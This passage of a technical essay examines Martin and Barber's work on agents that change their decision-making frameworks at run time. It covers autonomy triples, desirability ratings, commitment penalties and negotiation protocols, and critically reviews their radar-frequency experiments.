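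In its favour, the formula gives 1 to an agent that decides alone, as the scale requires, and approaches 0 as the group grows. The agent with three goals would score 0 for frequency, 1/3 for position and 1 for maintenance. The formula also works for the two joint masters, who would score 1/2 each, because it depends only on D, not on who has to obey.

Its weakness is that an equal share of the decision need not be an equal share of the influence, which depends on how the group decides. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote. If two of them vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, they split half the time, so the third agent's vote decides the outcome with probability 1/2, not 1/3. If the group needs unanimity instead, any member can block any plan.

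In Barber and colleagues' software, each member of a consensus group worked out frequencies for the whole group and estimated how much interference would remain. The group then adopted the plan with the lowest estimate. Although the members took part equally, an agent that didn't know about a nearby ship would tend to underestimate the interference, and the group could adopt its plan as a result.

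The numbers are therefore more reliable as a ranking than as a measurement. An agent in true consensus has more control than one that only obeys and less than one that decides alone, but a member of a pair doesn't necessarily have exactly half the freedom of an agent working alone.

### Supervisors and the agents they supervise

True consensus requires equal power, but people who decide together often have unequal power. A head of department, for example, may consult the staff and still have the largest say. Martin and Barber mention that the full version of their representation, from earlier papers, lets decision-makers have different strengths and so allows for supervisory and supervised roles. They left out these differences in the 2006 experiments and counted every agent in D equally.

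A supervised agent has some say in the decision but less than an equal share, so it falls between command-driven and true consensus. A supervisor has more than an equal share of the say but not all of it, so it falls between true consensus and locally autonomous/master.

Votes can illustrate these positions. Suppose a supervisor has two votes, two other agents have one each, and a plan needs more than half of the votes to pass. The supervisor has 1/2 of the voting strength and each of the others has 1/4. The supervisor needs one other agent's support to pass a plan, and the other two can't pass one without the supervisor, so all three can affect the outcome.

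If the supervisor gets one more vote, its share rises to 3/5 and the others have 1/5 each, so it has a majority and wins every time. The other two are still in D with positive shares, but they have no more influence than command-driven agents. A designer who wants supervised agents to influence decisions must choose the strengths and the voting rule together. The framework doesn't link the two because Martin and Barber deliberately left out the method of reaching agreement.

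### The earlier description in four parts

In 1998, before the project adopted the triple, McKay and Barber described an autonomy level by four values: responsibility, commitment, independence and authority. An agent had one set of these values for each goal it had some responsibility for. In their 2001 article for *Integrated Computer-Aided Engineering*, Barber and Martin kept the four parts but renamed two of them planning-responsibility and authority-over. They used the four to specify an agent's "problem-solving role", from which its level of autonomy arose.

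The triple had appeared by the time of the 2002 slides. Planning-responsibility corresponds roughly to D, the list of those who decide. Authority-over corresponds to C and kept its name. The triple also includes the goal, as G, whereas the older description was only attached to a goal. Independence has no set of its own in the triple.

In the 2006 article, commitment became a number separate from the triple. Each agent that joins a framework has a commitment value from 0 to 4, which represents how much that agent would lose by backing out. Keeping this value separate makes sense because who decides and who obeys are facts about the whole arrangement, but one follower may be more firmly committed to it than another.

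The more important change was to describe the arrangement among agents instead of each agent separately. With the four values, each agent has its own description, and the descriptions have to match. If a₁ is described as the master of a₀, then a₀ must be described as a follower of a₁. McKay and Barber therefore required agents to form an agreement about their levels whenever a level involved more than one of them. Agents still need to agree on a triple and keep consistent copies of it, but once they do, every agent's position follows from that triple. Two agents can't both be masters under one triple, because a master has to be the only member of D.

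### One framework for each goal

Two agents could still both be masters under different triples. To prevent this, Martin and Barber allow only one framework to be in force for a goal at any time.

Suppose that a₀ takes its frequency from a₁ under one framework but decides f₀ on its own under another. If a₁ assigns it frequency 7 and a₀ prefers 3, a₀ is committed to 7 under the first framework but may choose 3 under the second, so the frameworks don't determine which frequency it should use. Martin and Barber define any two frameworks that apply to the same goal as conflicting, and make each agent responsible for ensuring that none of its goals has more than one framework.

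The rule doesn't limit how many goals a framework can cover or how many frameworks an agent can take part in. An agent could in principle take part in a separate framework for every goal in the system.

When a framework covers several goals, however, the rule prevents agents from changing the arrangement for one goal alone. In the example, a₁ decides about f₀, f₁ and f₂ under a single framework. If a₀ wants to choose its own frequency, its new framework, ({a₀}, {f₀}, {a₀}), conflicts with the entire old one. The agents have to dissolve the old framework, and a₁ and a₂ then need a new arrangement for f₁ and f₂, even if they were content with the old one.

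They could avoid this by giving each ship's frequency goal a framework of its own from the start:

- ({a₁}, {f₀}, {a₀})
- ({a₁}, {f₁}, {a₁})
- ({a₁}, {f₂}, {a₂})

Agent a₀ could then leave without disturbing the others. But none of these frameworks requires a₁ to satisfy all three goals at once, and that requirement was the main reason for having one agent choose all the frequencies. Losing it might be acceptable to a group that expects its members to come and go, but probably not to one that shares a crowded band of frequencies.

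### Intending a goal and working on it together

Every goal in G must be one that some agent intends. Martin and Barber take the idea of intention from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent intends a goal when it has chosen and committed to it, and it will then try to achieve it. Martin and Barber add that no two agents can intend the same instance of a goal, even if they want the same thing.

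Martin and Barber give the example of a robot that has to get through a maze and a second agent that can rearrange the maze. Both may intend for the robot to get through, but Martin and Barber treat these as two goals that happen to look alike, one belonging to each agent. The second agent might be trying to help without the robot knowing it exists. If the two decide to work together, they set up a framework whose G contains both goals. If they later lose contact, that framework may have to be dissolved, but each agent still has its goal and can keep pursuing it.

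In earlier theories of joint intention, the group as a whole holds the commitment, and its members agree to work together at the same time as they commit to the goal. Martin and Barber object that members can't keep such an intention and pursue it independently once they are unable to cooperate. This is a good reason for agents that regroup often to keep their commitment to a goal separate from their agreement to work together. Otherwise, after every failed collaboration, they would have to adopt their goals again before they could continue alone.

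Keeping the intentions intact is also risky, because two agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way. The robot may head for a passage on the left just as the other agent closes it to open one on the right. In the ship example, if a₀ loses contact with a₁, it still has the goal of avoiding interference and can start choosing its own frequency, but it may well pick the one a₁ has just assigned to a₂.

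## How does a group change its levels while it is working?

If a₀ loses contact with a₁, it must change frameworks before it can pick a new frequency, because the current framework gives that choice to a₁. It has to leave that framework and adopt one that gives the choice to a₀. A change that involves other agents takes more work because they have to agree to it.

In Martin and Barber's account, agents need ways to represent frameworks, choose the one that suits their situation, and switch to it while the system runs. The (D, G, C) triple represents the frameworks. When an agent notices that its situation has changed, it rates the frameworks it might adopt and proposes the one it rates highest to the agents that framework would involve. If they agree, they all commit to the framework and record it.

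### The parts of a Sensible Agent

Each Sensible Agent divides this work among its four modules: the perspective modeler, the conflict resolution advisor, the autonomy reasoner and the action planner. Barber, McKay and colleagues describe these modules in a 2000 paper on the architecture.

Suppose another ship draws level with a₀'s. The perspective modeler updates the ship's position in a₀'s view of the world. If both agents plan to move to frequency 7, the conflict resolution advisor identifies the clash and recommends ways to resolve it. The autonomy reasoner considers whether the two should decide together, and the action planner then searches for frequencies as the chosen framework requires.

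In the demonstration by Barber and colleagues, the action planner had three search methods, one for each category on the spectrum. A locally autonomous agent treated every other radar's frequency as fixed and looked for a gap. A master chose its own frequency first, ignoring those of its followers, then chose one for each follower in turn. Each member of a consensus group planned as a master would, and the members then compared their plans. Changing level therefore changed an agent's search method as well as who gave the orders.

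### Noticing that a change is needed

Luck and colleagues say that "perhaps the major immediate difficulty" with the approach is recognizing when to adjust an agent's autonomy. They ask whether something should monitor the agent's performance, and how often, or whether the agent should decide for itself when to seek help. They credit a 1999 paper by Barber and Martin with some solutions but think many questions remain open.

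Barber and Martin's 2002 slides give part of an answer by listing events, called perturbations, that should prompt a group to reorganize. The group may miss its goals, lose a member or find that the way it has shared out decisions breaks its own policies. The environment may change too fast, for example by presenting too many targets. A single agent may realize that it can't meet its goals, run short of time or resources, or fail to do what it agreed to.

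These are mostly signs of trouble, and they don't show what caused it. A command-driven agent that still detects interference after obeying an order may have a master that decides badly, or one with outdated information about where the ships are. In the second case, the agent should tell the master that its information is outdated, as followers in the 2000 demonstration could. If the agent left the framework instead, it would lose the benefit of a coordinated plan, even though one message could have solved the problem.

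An agent that reconsiders its decision-making framework only when something goes wrong will also miss opportunities to improve it. Suppose three ships in a consensus group drift so far apart that their radars hardly affect one another. The group still keeps interference low, but its members are now exchanging proposals and votes for almost no gain. They would discover this only by comparing their framework with others while things were going well.

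Making that comparison constantly could take a lot of computation. A group of three has 49 possible frameworks for a single goal, and by the same count a group of eight has 255 × 255 = 65,025. Martin and Barber let the designer choose a short list of relevant frameworks, which makes frequent comparison practical but prevents the agents from finding a good framework the designer overlooked.

In the 2006 article, agents reconsider their framework when their situation changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. This deals with missed opportunities, but it assumes that an agent can tell which situation it is in. For the radar agents, the situation included the distance between the ships, and in half of the possible situations the agents could not sense one another's positions. Martin and Barber don't explain how an agent would know the distance in those situations. The experiments seem to have given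 the agents this information, so they tested how well agents respond to a new situation more than how well they recognize one.

### Rating the alternatives

Once an agent has identified its situation, it rates each framework it might adopt:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Benefit is the improvement in performance that the agent expects from replacing the current framework with the new one. Martin and Barber divide this improvement by the largest absolute value of expected performance so that they can weigh it against the costs. For the radars, better performance means less interference. The agents in the experiments based their expectations on stored records of earlier runs, but Martin and Barber also suggest using simple rules or learning by trial and error.

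The two main parts of cost are the penalty for breaking a commitment to the current framework and the resources needed for the change, such as radio bandwidth for negotiations. The agent adds these together using weights that the designer can adjust. For example, a designer whose ships share a crowded radio channel could give bandwidth a high weight.

Feasibility is whether the agents can set up the framework. In the experiments, it was 1 if the agent could communicate with every other agent in the framework and 0 otherwise, so a framework with only one agent was always feasible.

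This example uses invented numbers. Agent a₀ belongs to a consensus group whose radios have just failed, so the members can no longer exchange plans. It expects an average interference of 50 if nothing changes, 30 if it acts alone, and 20 if it obeys a master that chooses all the frequencies. The benefit of each alternative is the reduction in interference divided by 50, the largest of these values. This gives (50 − 30)/50 = 0.40 for acting alone and (50 − 20)/50 = 0.60 for obeying a master. Leaving the consensus group has a cost of 0.15 in either case, and the messages needed to set up the master's framework would add a cost of 0.05.

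| Possible framework | Benefit | Cost | Feasibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Obeying a master | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Agent a₀ chooses to act alone. If the radios worked and the other numbers stayed the same, obeying a master would score highest, at 0.40.

An agent changes framework only if some alternative scores more than 0, because keeping the current framework brings no improvement and has no cost, so it scores 0. If acting alone had a benefit of only 0.10 in the example, its score would be −0.05, and a₀ would stay in a consensus group that could no longer confer. This would be reasonable if the costs were accurate, since a₀ would lose more by leaving than it would gain.

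The formula works well when feasibility is either 0 or 1. But Martin and Barber also suggest that an agent might estimate how likely the others are to accept a proposal, and if feasibility can take values in between, the formula overrates proposals that will probably be refused. Suppose the radios work but there is only a 10% chance that the others will accept the master's framework. The formula gives 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04, which favors making the proposal. However, a₀ loses 0.05 by sending the messages even if the others refuse. If it leaves the consensus group only when they accept, its expected gain is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.15) − 0.05 = −0.005, so it would do slightly better not to make the proposal.

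More seriously, the formula leaves out how long a situation lasts. Performance is an average per unit of time, while an agent incurs the cost of switching only once. Less interference is worth much more over a day than over a minute, but the formula gives it the same benefit in both cases. A designer who knows roughly how long situations last can correct for this by giving costs more weight when situations are short. The agents in the experiments could not have made this correction themselves because they could not predict when the next change would come.

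The formula contains nothing about radars, but someone has to supply the performance estimates. An autonomy reasoner moved from ships to a factory would need new estimates before it could make sensible choices.

### Reaching an agreement

A framework with several members needs their consent. In 1998, McKay and Barber adapted the Contract Net Protocol for this purpose. In that protocol, an agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent awards it to one of them. It was meant for groups whose structure the designer had already fixed. Sensible Agents also had to negotiate the structure, so McKay and Barber extended the protocol to cover agreements about autonomy levels as well as task allocation.

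The version in the 2006 article has three phases:

1. An agent proposes a framework by sending the full triple to every other agent it involves. They can reply with counter-proposals.
2. The agents accept or reject the proposals according to their own desirability ratings.
3. The agents receive confirmation that they have established the framework or failed to.

One agent acts as conversation manager and coordinates the messages among all the agents in that negotiation. A manager is most clearly needed when there are three or more agents. Suppose a₀ proposes that a₁ choose all the frequencies, and a₁ accepts but a₂ refuses. If each agent knew only its own answer, a₁ might start sending orders to a₂, which never agreed to obey them. A manager can collect both replies and tell everyone that the proposal has failed. Managing a conversation doesn't make an agent the master, so a₀ could do it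 while proposing to become a follower.

*A Communication Protocol Supporting Dynamic Autonomy Agreements in Multi-agent Systems* (Barber, Martin and McKay, 2000) documents the protocol's messages and properties in full.

The radar agents had little reason to disagree about proposals, because their benefits came from the performance of the whole system. Two agents with the same information would expect the same improvement and could differ only over costs. Agents with separate interests would find it harder to agree. Barber and Martin require the members of a coalition to agree explicitly on each decision-maker's degree of autonomy, and require the arrangement to benefit the members. A framework that helps a₀ but harms a₂ doesn't meet the second requirement. The protocol would let a₂ reject it but can't guarantee an acceptable alternative, so the group may keep a framework that nobody likes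 much.

After a successful negotiation, each member records the new framework in its intentional model, which lists its own goals and what it believes about the goals of others. Martin and Barber call this making an assignment. From then on, the agent must make decisions about those goals as the framework specifies.

The members' records may still fail to match. Suppose a₀ is the conversation manager, all three agents accept a₁ as master, and the confirmation to a₁ gets lost. Agent a₀ then waits for orders from a₁, which hasn't recorded that it is the master. Requiring a receipt doesn't solve the problem, because the receipt can get lost too. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

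Martin and Barber accept this uncertainty. The agents carry on as if everyone had understood, and if they turn out to be wrong, they try again or set up a different framework. This is sensible for radars, where a misunderstanding causes some extra interference for a while. It would be less acceptable for two aircraft that each believed the other was responsible for avoiding a collision.

Negotiating also takes time, during which the old framework stays in effect. Martin and Barber acknowledge that a new framework may take effect several time units after the situation changes, but they treat the delay as negligible because each situation in their experiments lasted much longer, at 150 time units. That seems fair, since a delay of three units, for example, would take up only 2% of that time. The same delay would take up 30% of a situation that lasted ten units.

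### The price of leaving

An agreement is of little use if its members abandon it as soon as something slightly better comes along. A master can't plan frequencies for three ships if two of the agents may stop obeying at any moment. The penalty for breaking a commitment is meant to discourage members from leaving.

In the experiments, the commitment value was 1 for frameworks with one member and 2 for frameworks with two or more, out of a maximum of 4. Agents included the penalty in the cost of switching, which made them less willing to change even though nobody collected a payment.

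In the illustration, a₀ would have had a commitment of 2 to its consensus group, so its penalty of 0.15 is 0.075 per point of commitment. With a commitment of 4, the penalty would have been 0.30 and the score for acting alone would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, but a₀ would still have left. If the benefit of acting alone, before the penalty, had been 0.25, a₀ would have left with a commitment of 2 but stayed with 4.

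Strong commitments are useful because agents that change frameworks abandon the solution they were developing and start again, and interference stays high in the meantime. Without a penalty for switching, agents that found two frameworks almost equally good might keep moving between them as their estimates went up and down. The penalty prevents small fluctuations from causing a switch in either direction.

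Stronger commitments slow adaptation. An agent with a strong commitment will keep a poor framework until the loss becomes large, and will keep it indefinitely if the loss stays just below that point. How strong commitments should be depends on how often the situation changes and how reliable the agents' estimates are. Martin and Barber leave this choice to the designer. Their values of 1 and 2 make an agent more reluctant to leave a group than to stop working alone, which is reasonable because leaving a group disrupts other agents too.

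Only the agent that starts the break-up bears the penalty. Among self-interested agents, this could keep a bad framework in place. Suppose each of three members would gain 0.10 if the framework ended, but whoever ended it would lose 0.15. The group would have a net gain of 0.15, but the member who ended the framework would have a net loss of 0.05, so each member would do better to wait for another to act. The radar agents avoided this problem because each counted the improvement to the whole system as a benefit.

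A penalty that exists only in an agent's calculations also works only if the agent's designer programmed it to count the penalty. Martin and Barber wrote all the agents in their experiments, so they could make every one count it. If other people's agents joined, the group would probably need explicit payments and someone to enforce them.

### When the messages stop

An agent can leave a framework without permission by telling the other members that it is no longer taking part, which dissolves the whole framework. But communication failure is one of the main reasons to leave, and an agent that has lost contact can't tell the others that it is leaving.

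Martin and Barber clearly intend such an agent to be able to act. They want agents to "eventually take initiative" when they are waiting for orders, and their feasibility rule allows an agent to work alone when it can't reach anyone. The difficulty is ending the old framework. The 2006 article says agents do this by message but doesn't specify what happens if the message fails to arrive.

The paper seems to let the agent leave anyway. Each agent is responsible for its own record, so a₀ can delete the old framework from its record even if a₁ doesn't hear about it. This gets a₀ working again, but a₁ still believes that it is the master and that a₀ is on the frequency a₁ last assigned. It will plan around that frequency and may assign another ship the frequency a₀ is actually using. When the radios work again, the two agents will have different frameworks for the same goal and will have to negotiate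 a new one.

A follower also has to decide when to give up on its master, and silence alone is poor evidence that the link has failed. The masters in the 2006 experiments didn't look for new frequencies when none of the radars they managed had interference, so a follower might hear nothing because all was well. Silence combined with interference is stronger evidence, but the master may still be searching for a solution, and "eventually" doesn't specify how long to wait. A follower will break up a working group if it gives up too soon, or stay on a bad frequency needlessly if it waits too long.

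In the experiments, communication either worked for every agent or failed for all of them, which avoided the hardest cases. A real group could easily lose one link and keep the others. Agent a₁ might still be in contact with a₂ but not with a₀, and two of the three would then continue under a framework that the third had left.

A designer could reduce the confusion by making every framework expire at a set time unless its members renew it. If the radios failed, a₀ and a₁ would both know when a₀ no longer had to obey, without exchanging another message. The renewals would use some bandwidth, and a₀ would still have to keep its old frequency until the framework expired.

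## Did changing levels improve results in the radar experiments?

Changing levels improved results in every test that compared it with staying at one level. Martin and Barber simulated 20 scenarios in which the ships' circumstances kept changing. In all 20, groups that changed their frameworks had less radar interference than groups that kept one framework throughout. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from changing who made the decisions, because the levels also differed in other ways.

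*An approach for decisionmaking and control in geographically distributed systems* (Macfadzean and Barber, 1995) discussed radar frequencies as a use for agents that could switch between two levels, local and command-driven. Barber and colleagues demonstrated a version with the whole spectrum in 2000, but their short paper describes the software and reports no results. Barber and Martin's 2002 slides compare frameworks by how long a group takes to find a solution and how many solutions it attempts on average. The 2006 article instead measures the interference affecting the radars while the agents work.

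### Three ships and a fishing boat

The main experiments had three ships spaced evenly around a central point, each with one radar and one agent to control its frequency. A fourth ship at the centre represented a fishing boat or some other outside source of radar signals. Its radar had half the strength of the others, and no agent could change its frequency. The agents therefore had to avoid its frequency as well as one another's.

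Martin and Barber calculated interference from distance and frequency. Two full-strength radars in the same place on the same frequency interfere at a level of 100. The level falls steadily as the ships move apart or their frequencies diverge, and it reaches 0 at a threshold. Let D be the distance at which radars on the same frequency stop interfering, and F the frequency difference at which radars in the same place stop interfering. A formula that fits this description is:

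interference = 100 × (1 − distance/D − frequency difference/F), or 0 where this would be negative

Two ships half the distance D apart and on the same frequency would interfere at a level of 50. Moving one radar's frequency by a quarter of F would reduce the interference to 25, and moving it by half of F would reduce it to 0.

A radar's interference is the sum of what it receives from every source, so it can exceed 100. System interference is the sum across the three agents' radars, and Martin and Barber averaged it over the 150 time units of each run. The average therefore depends on how quickly a group finds a solution as well as how good the solution is. A group that has a system interference of 60 for half of the run and then finds a solution with no interference averages 30, the same as a group that gets down to 30 immediately and never improves.

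Four features defined a situation:

- Communication: either every agent could reach every other agent, or none could reach any.
- Position sensing: either the agents knew exactly where the other ships were, or every other ship appeared to be very far away, with a certainty of 0%.
- Direction of interference: either radars interfered in all directions, or they interfered only with radars to their north or level with them.
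- Distance from the centre: this had nine values, from 0 to 58.

These make 2 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 72 situations. The problem is hardest at a distance of 0, where all the ships are in the same place. At a distance of 58, the ships are too far apart to interfere with each other, whatever frequencies they use.

The three agents could arrange themselves in five ways. All could act alone, all could form a consensus group, or one could be master of the other two. In the two mixed arrangements, a pair worked together, either as master and follower or in consensus, while the third agent acted alone. Martin and Barber chose these five global frameworks to cover the extremes and some combinations.

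### How the agents searched at each level

In each processing phase, an agent could try once to find better frequencies. The agents then acted, the simulator updated their surroundings, and the agents read their sensors again before the next phase.

An agent acting alone needed only one phase, because it could choose a frequency and switch to it without waiting. A master needed two phases, one to find a set of frequencies, change its own frequency and send out orders, and another for its followers to receive and obey them.

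A consensus group needed at least three phases. In the first, each member sent the others its plan for the whole group and an up-to-date description of its own radar, including its position. In the second, each member used these descriptions to judge the plans and voted for one of them or for keeping the current frequencies. In the third, the members counted the votes, used a fixed rule to break any ties, and carried out the winning plan.

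The delays can reasonably be attributed to the levels themselves, but the agents also followed different rules about which solutions to accept, and those differences do not follow from who has control.

A search for good frequencies can get stuck at a set that no small change improves, even though a much better set exists. To escape, an agent may have to accept a worse set for a while. An agent acting alone had a one in two chance of adopting a new frequency that would raise system interference by no more than 15%, but it never accepted a larger increase. Masters adopted only solutions that they expected to be strictly better than the current one, and consensus members made their proposals in the same way.

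Martin and Barber justify the difference by pointing to the master's central control. This has some merit, because a master can move several radars at once and so directly reach a combination that a lone agent could reach only through worse ones. But a master does not always find that combination, and one that is wrong about where the ships are may reject a change that would have helped. In the 2000 demonstration by Barber and colleagues, too, only the lone agent made random jumps. It switched to a random frequency if it found nothing before a randomly chosen time limit, while a master that found nothing started planning again.

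Lone agents also had a one in four chance of staying on their current frequency in any phase, even when they had interference. Martin and Barber included this because changing frequency uses more resources than staying put. It may also have helped prevent repeated clashes, since two neighbours that both move after a clash can easily clash again, and this is less likely if one of them occasionally stays put.

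So if agents acting alone did better than agents under a master in some situation, the reason might have been their freedom to decide or their better method of escaping dead ends. The comparison would have been cleaner if every level had used the same rule for accepting solutions.

Agents in a consensus group told one another where they were, while a master's followers only waited for orders. When the agents could not sense positions, a consensus group with working radios could still find out where everyone was, but a master kept planning for ships that seemed to be very far away. This advantage comes from sharing information, which a master could also arrange by asking its followers to report their positions. So a win for consensus over a master does not show that sharing the decision helped.

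Although these differences matter little in deciding whether the programs should switch levels, they are important for finding out whether control over decisions alone affects performance.

### No framework was best everywhere

Martin and Barber tested whether the best framework depends on the situation by running all five frameworks in all 72 situations. They ran each of the 360 cases 200 times from different starting frequencies, for a total of 72,000 runs.

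Some starting frequencies are already good, so every framework does well from them. To keep this from hiding the differences between frameworks, Martin and Barber compared each framework's interference with the average of all five from the same start. If the five averaged 50 and one of them had 40, that one scored (40 − 50)/50 = −0.20, or 20% less interference than average. They then averaged each framework's scores over the 200 starts. The margins of error were so small that most of the differences between frameworks were statistically significant.

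A relative score treats large and small problems alike. Cutting interference from 200 to 160 scores the same as cutting it from 2 to 1.6, though the second reduction is too small to justify reorganizing a fleet. For the absolute differences, Martin and Barber refer readers to Martin's dissertation, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for multi-agent systems*.

The table gives the share of situations in which each framework was best. The mixed frameworks differed somewhat with eight agents, so two rows apply to only one group size.

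| Global framework | Three agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| All acting alone | 44% | 31% |
| All in consensus | 13% | 21% |
| One master over all the others | 4% | 6% |
| Master and follower(s), with the rest acting alone | 13% | 3% |
| Two in consensus, with the third acting alone | 0% | – |
| Consensus combined with master and followers | – | 4% |
| Tie, or no clear winner | 26% | 36% |

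The results support the hypothesis that the best framework depends on the situation. Even the most successful framework, in which every agent acted alone, was the clear winner in fewer than half of the situations. As the group grew from three agents to eight, consensus became the best choice slightly more often, but Martin and Barber found no other significant trend. The share of situations in which acting alone was best went up and down, from 29% with six agents to 47% with seven.

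The percentages for three agents mean that acting alone won in 32 situations, consensus in 9, a single master in 3, and the master and follower with a lone agent in 9, while 19 had no clear winner. Eight of those 19 are the situations at a distance of 58, which had to be ties because interference there is always 0, whatever the framework.

Acting alone won in 32 situations, which is also the number of situations in which the agents could not communicate and the framework could make a difference. Communication was down in 36 of the 72 situations, but the framework could make no difference in 4 of those, which were at a distance of 58. The totals alone do not prove that these are the same 32 situations, but it would not be surprising if they were, because a master without a radio can't give orders and a consensus group without radios can't compare proposals. Martin and Barber contrast acting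 alone when communication is down with consensus when it is available.

If the match is real, one framework most often beat the others because the others had stopped working. This is still a reason to change frameworks, but not a very surprising one. The cases in which all five could work are more informative. On this reading there were 32 of them, excluding those at a distance of 58. Consensus did best in 9, the master and follower with a lone agent in 9, and a single master in 3. The other 11 had no clear winner. The best framework would therefore have varied even when the radios worked.

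### Twenty scenarios

Changing frameworks adds overhead, so these results are not enough to decide whether agents should do it. Martin and Barber therefore tested groups in scenarios of 27 consecutive situations, each lasting 150 time units.

Each time the situation changed, the simulator randomly set whether communication worked, whether the agents could sense positions, and in which directions the radars interfered. The distance followed a fixed pattern, with the ships moving outward step by step and then back in.

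Martin and Barber generated 20 scenarios and ran seven policies in each. Five policies each kept one of the five global frameworks for the whole scenario. The adaptive policy let the agents use the desirability rating to choose a framework when the situation changed. The last policy picked frameworks at random, to test whether change alone would help. Agents without a working radio would have had trouble agreeing on a random choice, so the experimenters gave all the agents the same random number generator and starting value.

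The adaptive policy had the lowest interference in all 20 scenarios. If each scenario had been a coin toss between it and a particular rival, its chance of beating that rival in all 20 would have been 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Martin and Barber show the size of the lead in charts but do not state it in the text. They report similar results for groups of four to eight agents, with no sign that the improvement became less significant in larger groups.

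The adaptive policy also outperformed the random one, so changing frameworks was not enough on its own. But the random policy was a weak baseline. When communication failed, it still chose among all five frameworks with equal probability, so four times out of five it picked one in which at least two agents depended on messages that could not arrive. A random choice among only the workable frameworks would have been a harder test of the agents' judgment.

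### How much did the agents know?

The adaptive agents could look up how each framework had performed in each of the 72 situations during the earlier 72,000 runs. Those runs used the same simulator, the same run length and random starting frequencies. The records therefore indicated which framework would probably do best in every situation the agents could meet.

With such good information, the result was close to a mathematical certainty. Let w(x) be the share of time that a group spends in situation x, and p(x, f) the average interference in that situation under framework f. If changing frameworks costs nothing and every framework is always available, then:

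Σ w(x) × min p(x, f) ≤ min Σ w(x) × p(x, f)

Both sums are over the situations, and both minima are over the frameworks. The left side is the average for a group that uses the best framework in each situation, and the right side is the average for the best single framework. The left side can never be larger, because the group could choose the same framework every time. It is smaller whenever no single framework is best in every situation that occurs.

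The scenarios therefore mainly tested whether the drawbacks of changing frameworks would cancel a gain that was already there. They did not, but one feature of the simulation kept them small. The simulator gave every radar a new random frequency at the start of each situation. Martin and Barber did this to stop the group from settling down with nothing left to do, but it also meant the agents had no good solution to lose when they changed frameworks. Real ships would not lose their frequencies whenever a radio failed, and a group that had found good ones might do better to keep its framework.

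Martin and Barber present the records as part of the experiment, not as a method for real systems, where nobody could try every framework hundreds of times in every situation beforehand. They add that experiments in Martin's dissertation used a simple set of rules to estimate the benefits and produced similar results, so agents do not need a large store of prior knowledge.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the method needs too much data, but it less clearly answers the complaint that the agents knew too much. The 2006 article does not list the rules or say how their author arrived at them. If someone wrote them after studying the results for the 72 situations, the rules would contain much the same knowledge in a shorter form. Testing rules in situations their author had never seen, or letting the agents learn from their own mistakes, would have been a stronger reply. Barber and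 colleagues had said in 2000 that Sensible Agents could learn which autonomy levels suit which situations, but the agents in the 2006 experiments relied on records.

### The missing rival

None of the fixed policies could respond to a broken radio. A consensus group under a fixed policy stayed a consensus group for all 150 time units, even if no message could get through, and communication was down for an average of half of each scenario. Most engineers would probably add a fallback rule, such as "decide together, but if the radios fail, act alone".

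Suppose, for example, that a consensus group averages 20 when the radios work and 60 when they don't, while agents acting alone average 30 either way.

| Policy | Radios work half the time | Radios work 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always consensus | 40 | 22 |
| Always alone | 30 | 30 |
| Consensus, or alone if the radios fail | 25 | 20.5 |

When radios fail half the time, changing frameworks reduces interference by 17% compared with the best fixed policy, from 30 to 25. A 50% failure rate is a harsh assumption for most fleets, and with more reliable radios the reduction is only 7%, from 22 to 20.5. The advantage of an adaptive group in Martin and Barber's scenarios also depended on how often each situation came up.

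The rule in the last row of the table needs no records or ratings, and it needs negotiation only to set up the consensus group again when the radios recover. In the real experiment, if acting alone did win the 32 situations suggested above, this rule would have chosen the clear winner in 41 of the 53 situations that had one, so it might have captured most of the improvement.

A group with this rule already changes its decision-making framework at run time, because acting alone and deciding together are different frameworks. Its success would therefore support the idea. But Martin and Barber also proposed that agents rate several frameworks and negotiate over which to adopt. The experiments show that groups able to change frameworks did better than groups that could not, but they do not show how much the ratings and negotiations add to one well-chosen rule. The similar results from Martin's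 simple rules suggest that a designer might need only a fairly simple mechanism.

### When the result should carry over

Martin and Barber do not offer the radar results as a guide to which framework other systems should use. They point out that a system with a poor method of negotiation might do badly whenever several agents share a decision, and that nobody could predict this from the radar figures. They do think that the case for adaptation carries over to another system if three conditions hold:

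1. The agents' situation changes during normal operation.
2. It does not change faster than the agents can respond and solve a problem.
3. The framework that performs best varies across the situations the agents may meet, by a useful margin.

A designer can often judge the first two in advance. The second, for instance, is easy to check against the number of phases. If situations lasted only two phases, a consensus group could never put a plan into effect before the situation changed again.

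The third condition is much harder to check. Martin and Barber needed 360 cases to establish it for the radars, and a designer would have to make a similar comparison, or have good reason to expect its outcome, before relying on the result. The condition also requires a useful margin, so counting wins is not enough. A framework that performs best in a third of the situations, but only by 1%, would hardly justify the effort of switching to it.

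The agents must also be able to tell which framework suits their situation. Elsewhere in the article, Martin and Barber require agents to do this "with reasonable success", but they leave it out of the three conditions. In the radar experiments, agents could use the records to do this. Agents that regularly misjudged their situation could meet all three conditions and still do worse than a group that never changed frameworks.

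All the radar agents were identical, and no people took part. Martin and Barber chose this setup to show that better performance alone could justify adaptation, without differences in skill or concerns about safety and trust. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because if one agent had been a much better planner than the others, it would have been obvious that it should sometimes take charge.

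Using identical agents also limits what a designer of a mixed group can learn from the experiments. Among identical agents, it makes little difference whether a₀ or a₁ is the master, except where they have different information or positions. In a group of one person and two programs, the choice of master could matter a great deal. The person might know things the programs do not, or might take several minutes to answer a message that a program could answer at once. A framework whose three phases are quick among programs could then be too slow to use.

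## Is it true of other agent groups that no one arrangement is best?

Researchers who study other agent groups generally agree that no single arrangement suits every situation, according to Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*. That is a reason to choose an arrangement to suit the task, but the case for changing it while the agents work rests on three claims:

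1. The best arrangement varies from one task to another.
2. The best arrangement varies during a single task.
3. Switching during a task brings a gain that outweighs its cost.

Studies of other systems provide good evidence that the best arrangement differs from task to task. They provide some evidence that switching arrangements can help, but almost none that the best arrangement changes partway through a task.

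### Central and distributed control

In a hierarchy, the agents at the top have a broad view of the problem and direct the agents below them. Horling and Lesser explain that this lets a large group work in parallel, since each agent deals with only a few others. But the group may stop functioning if the top agent fails, and a manager may receive more reports than it can process.

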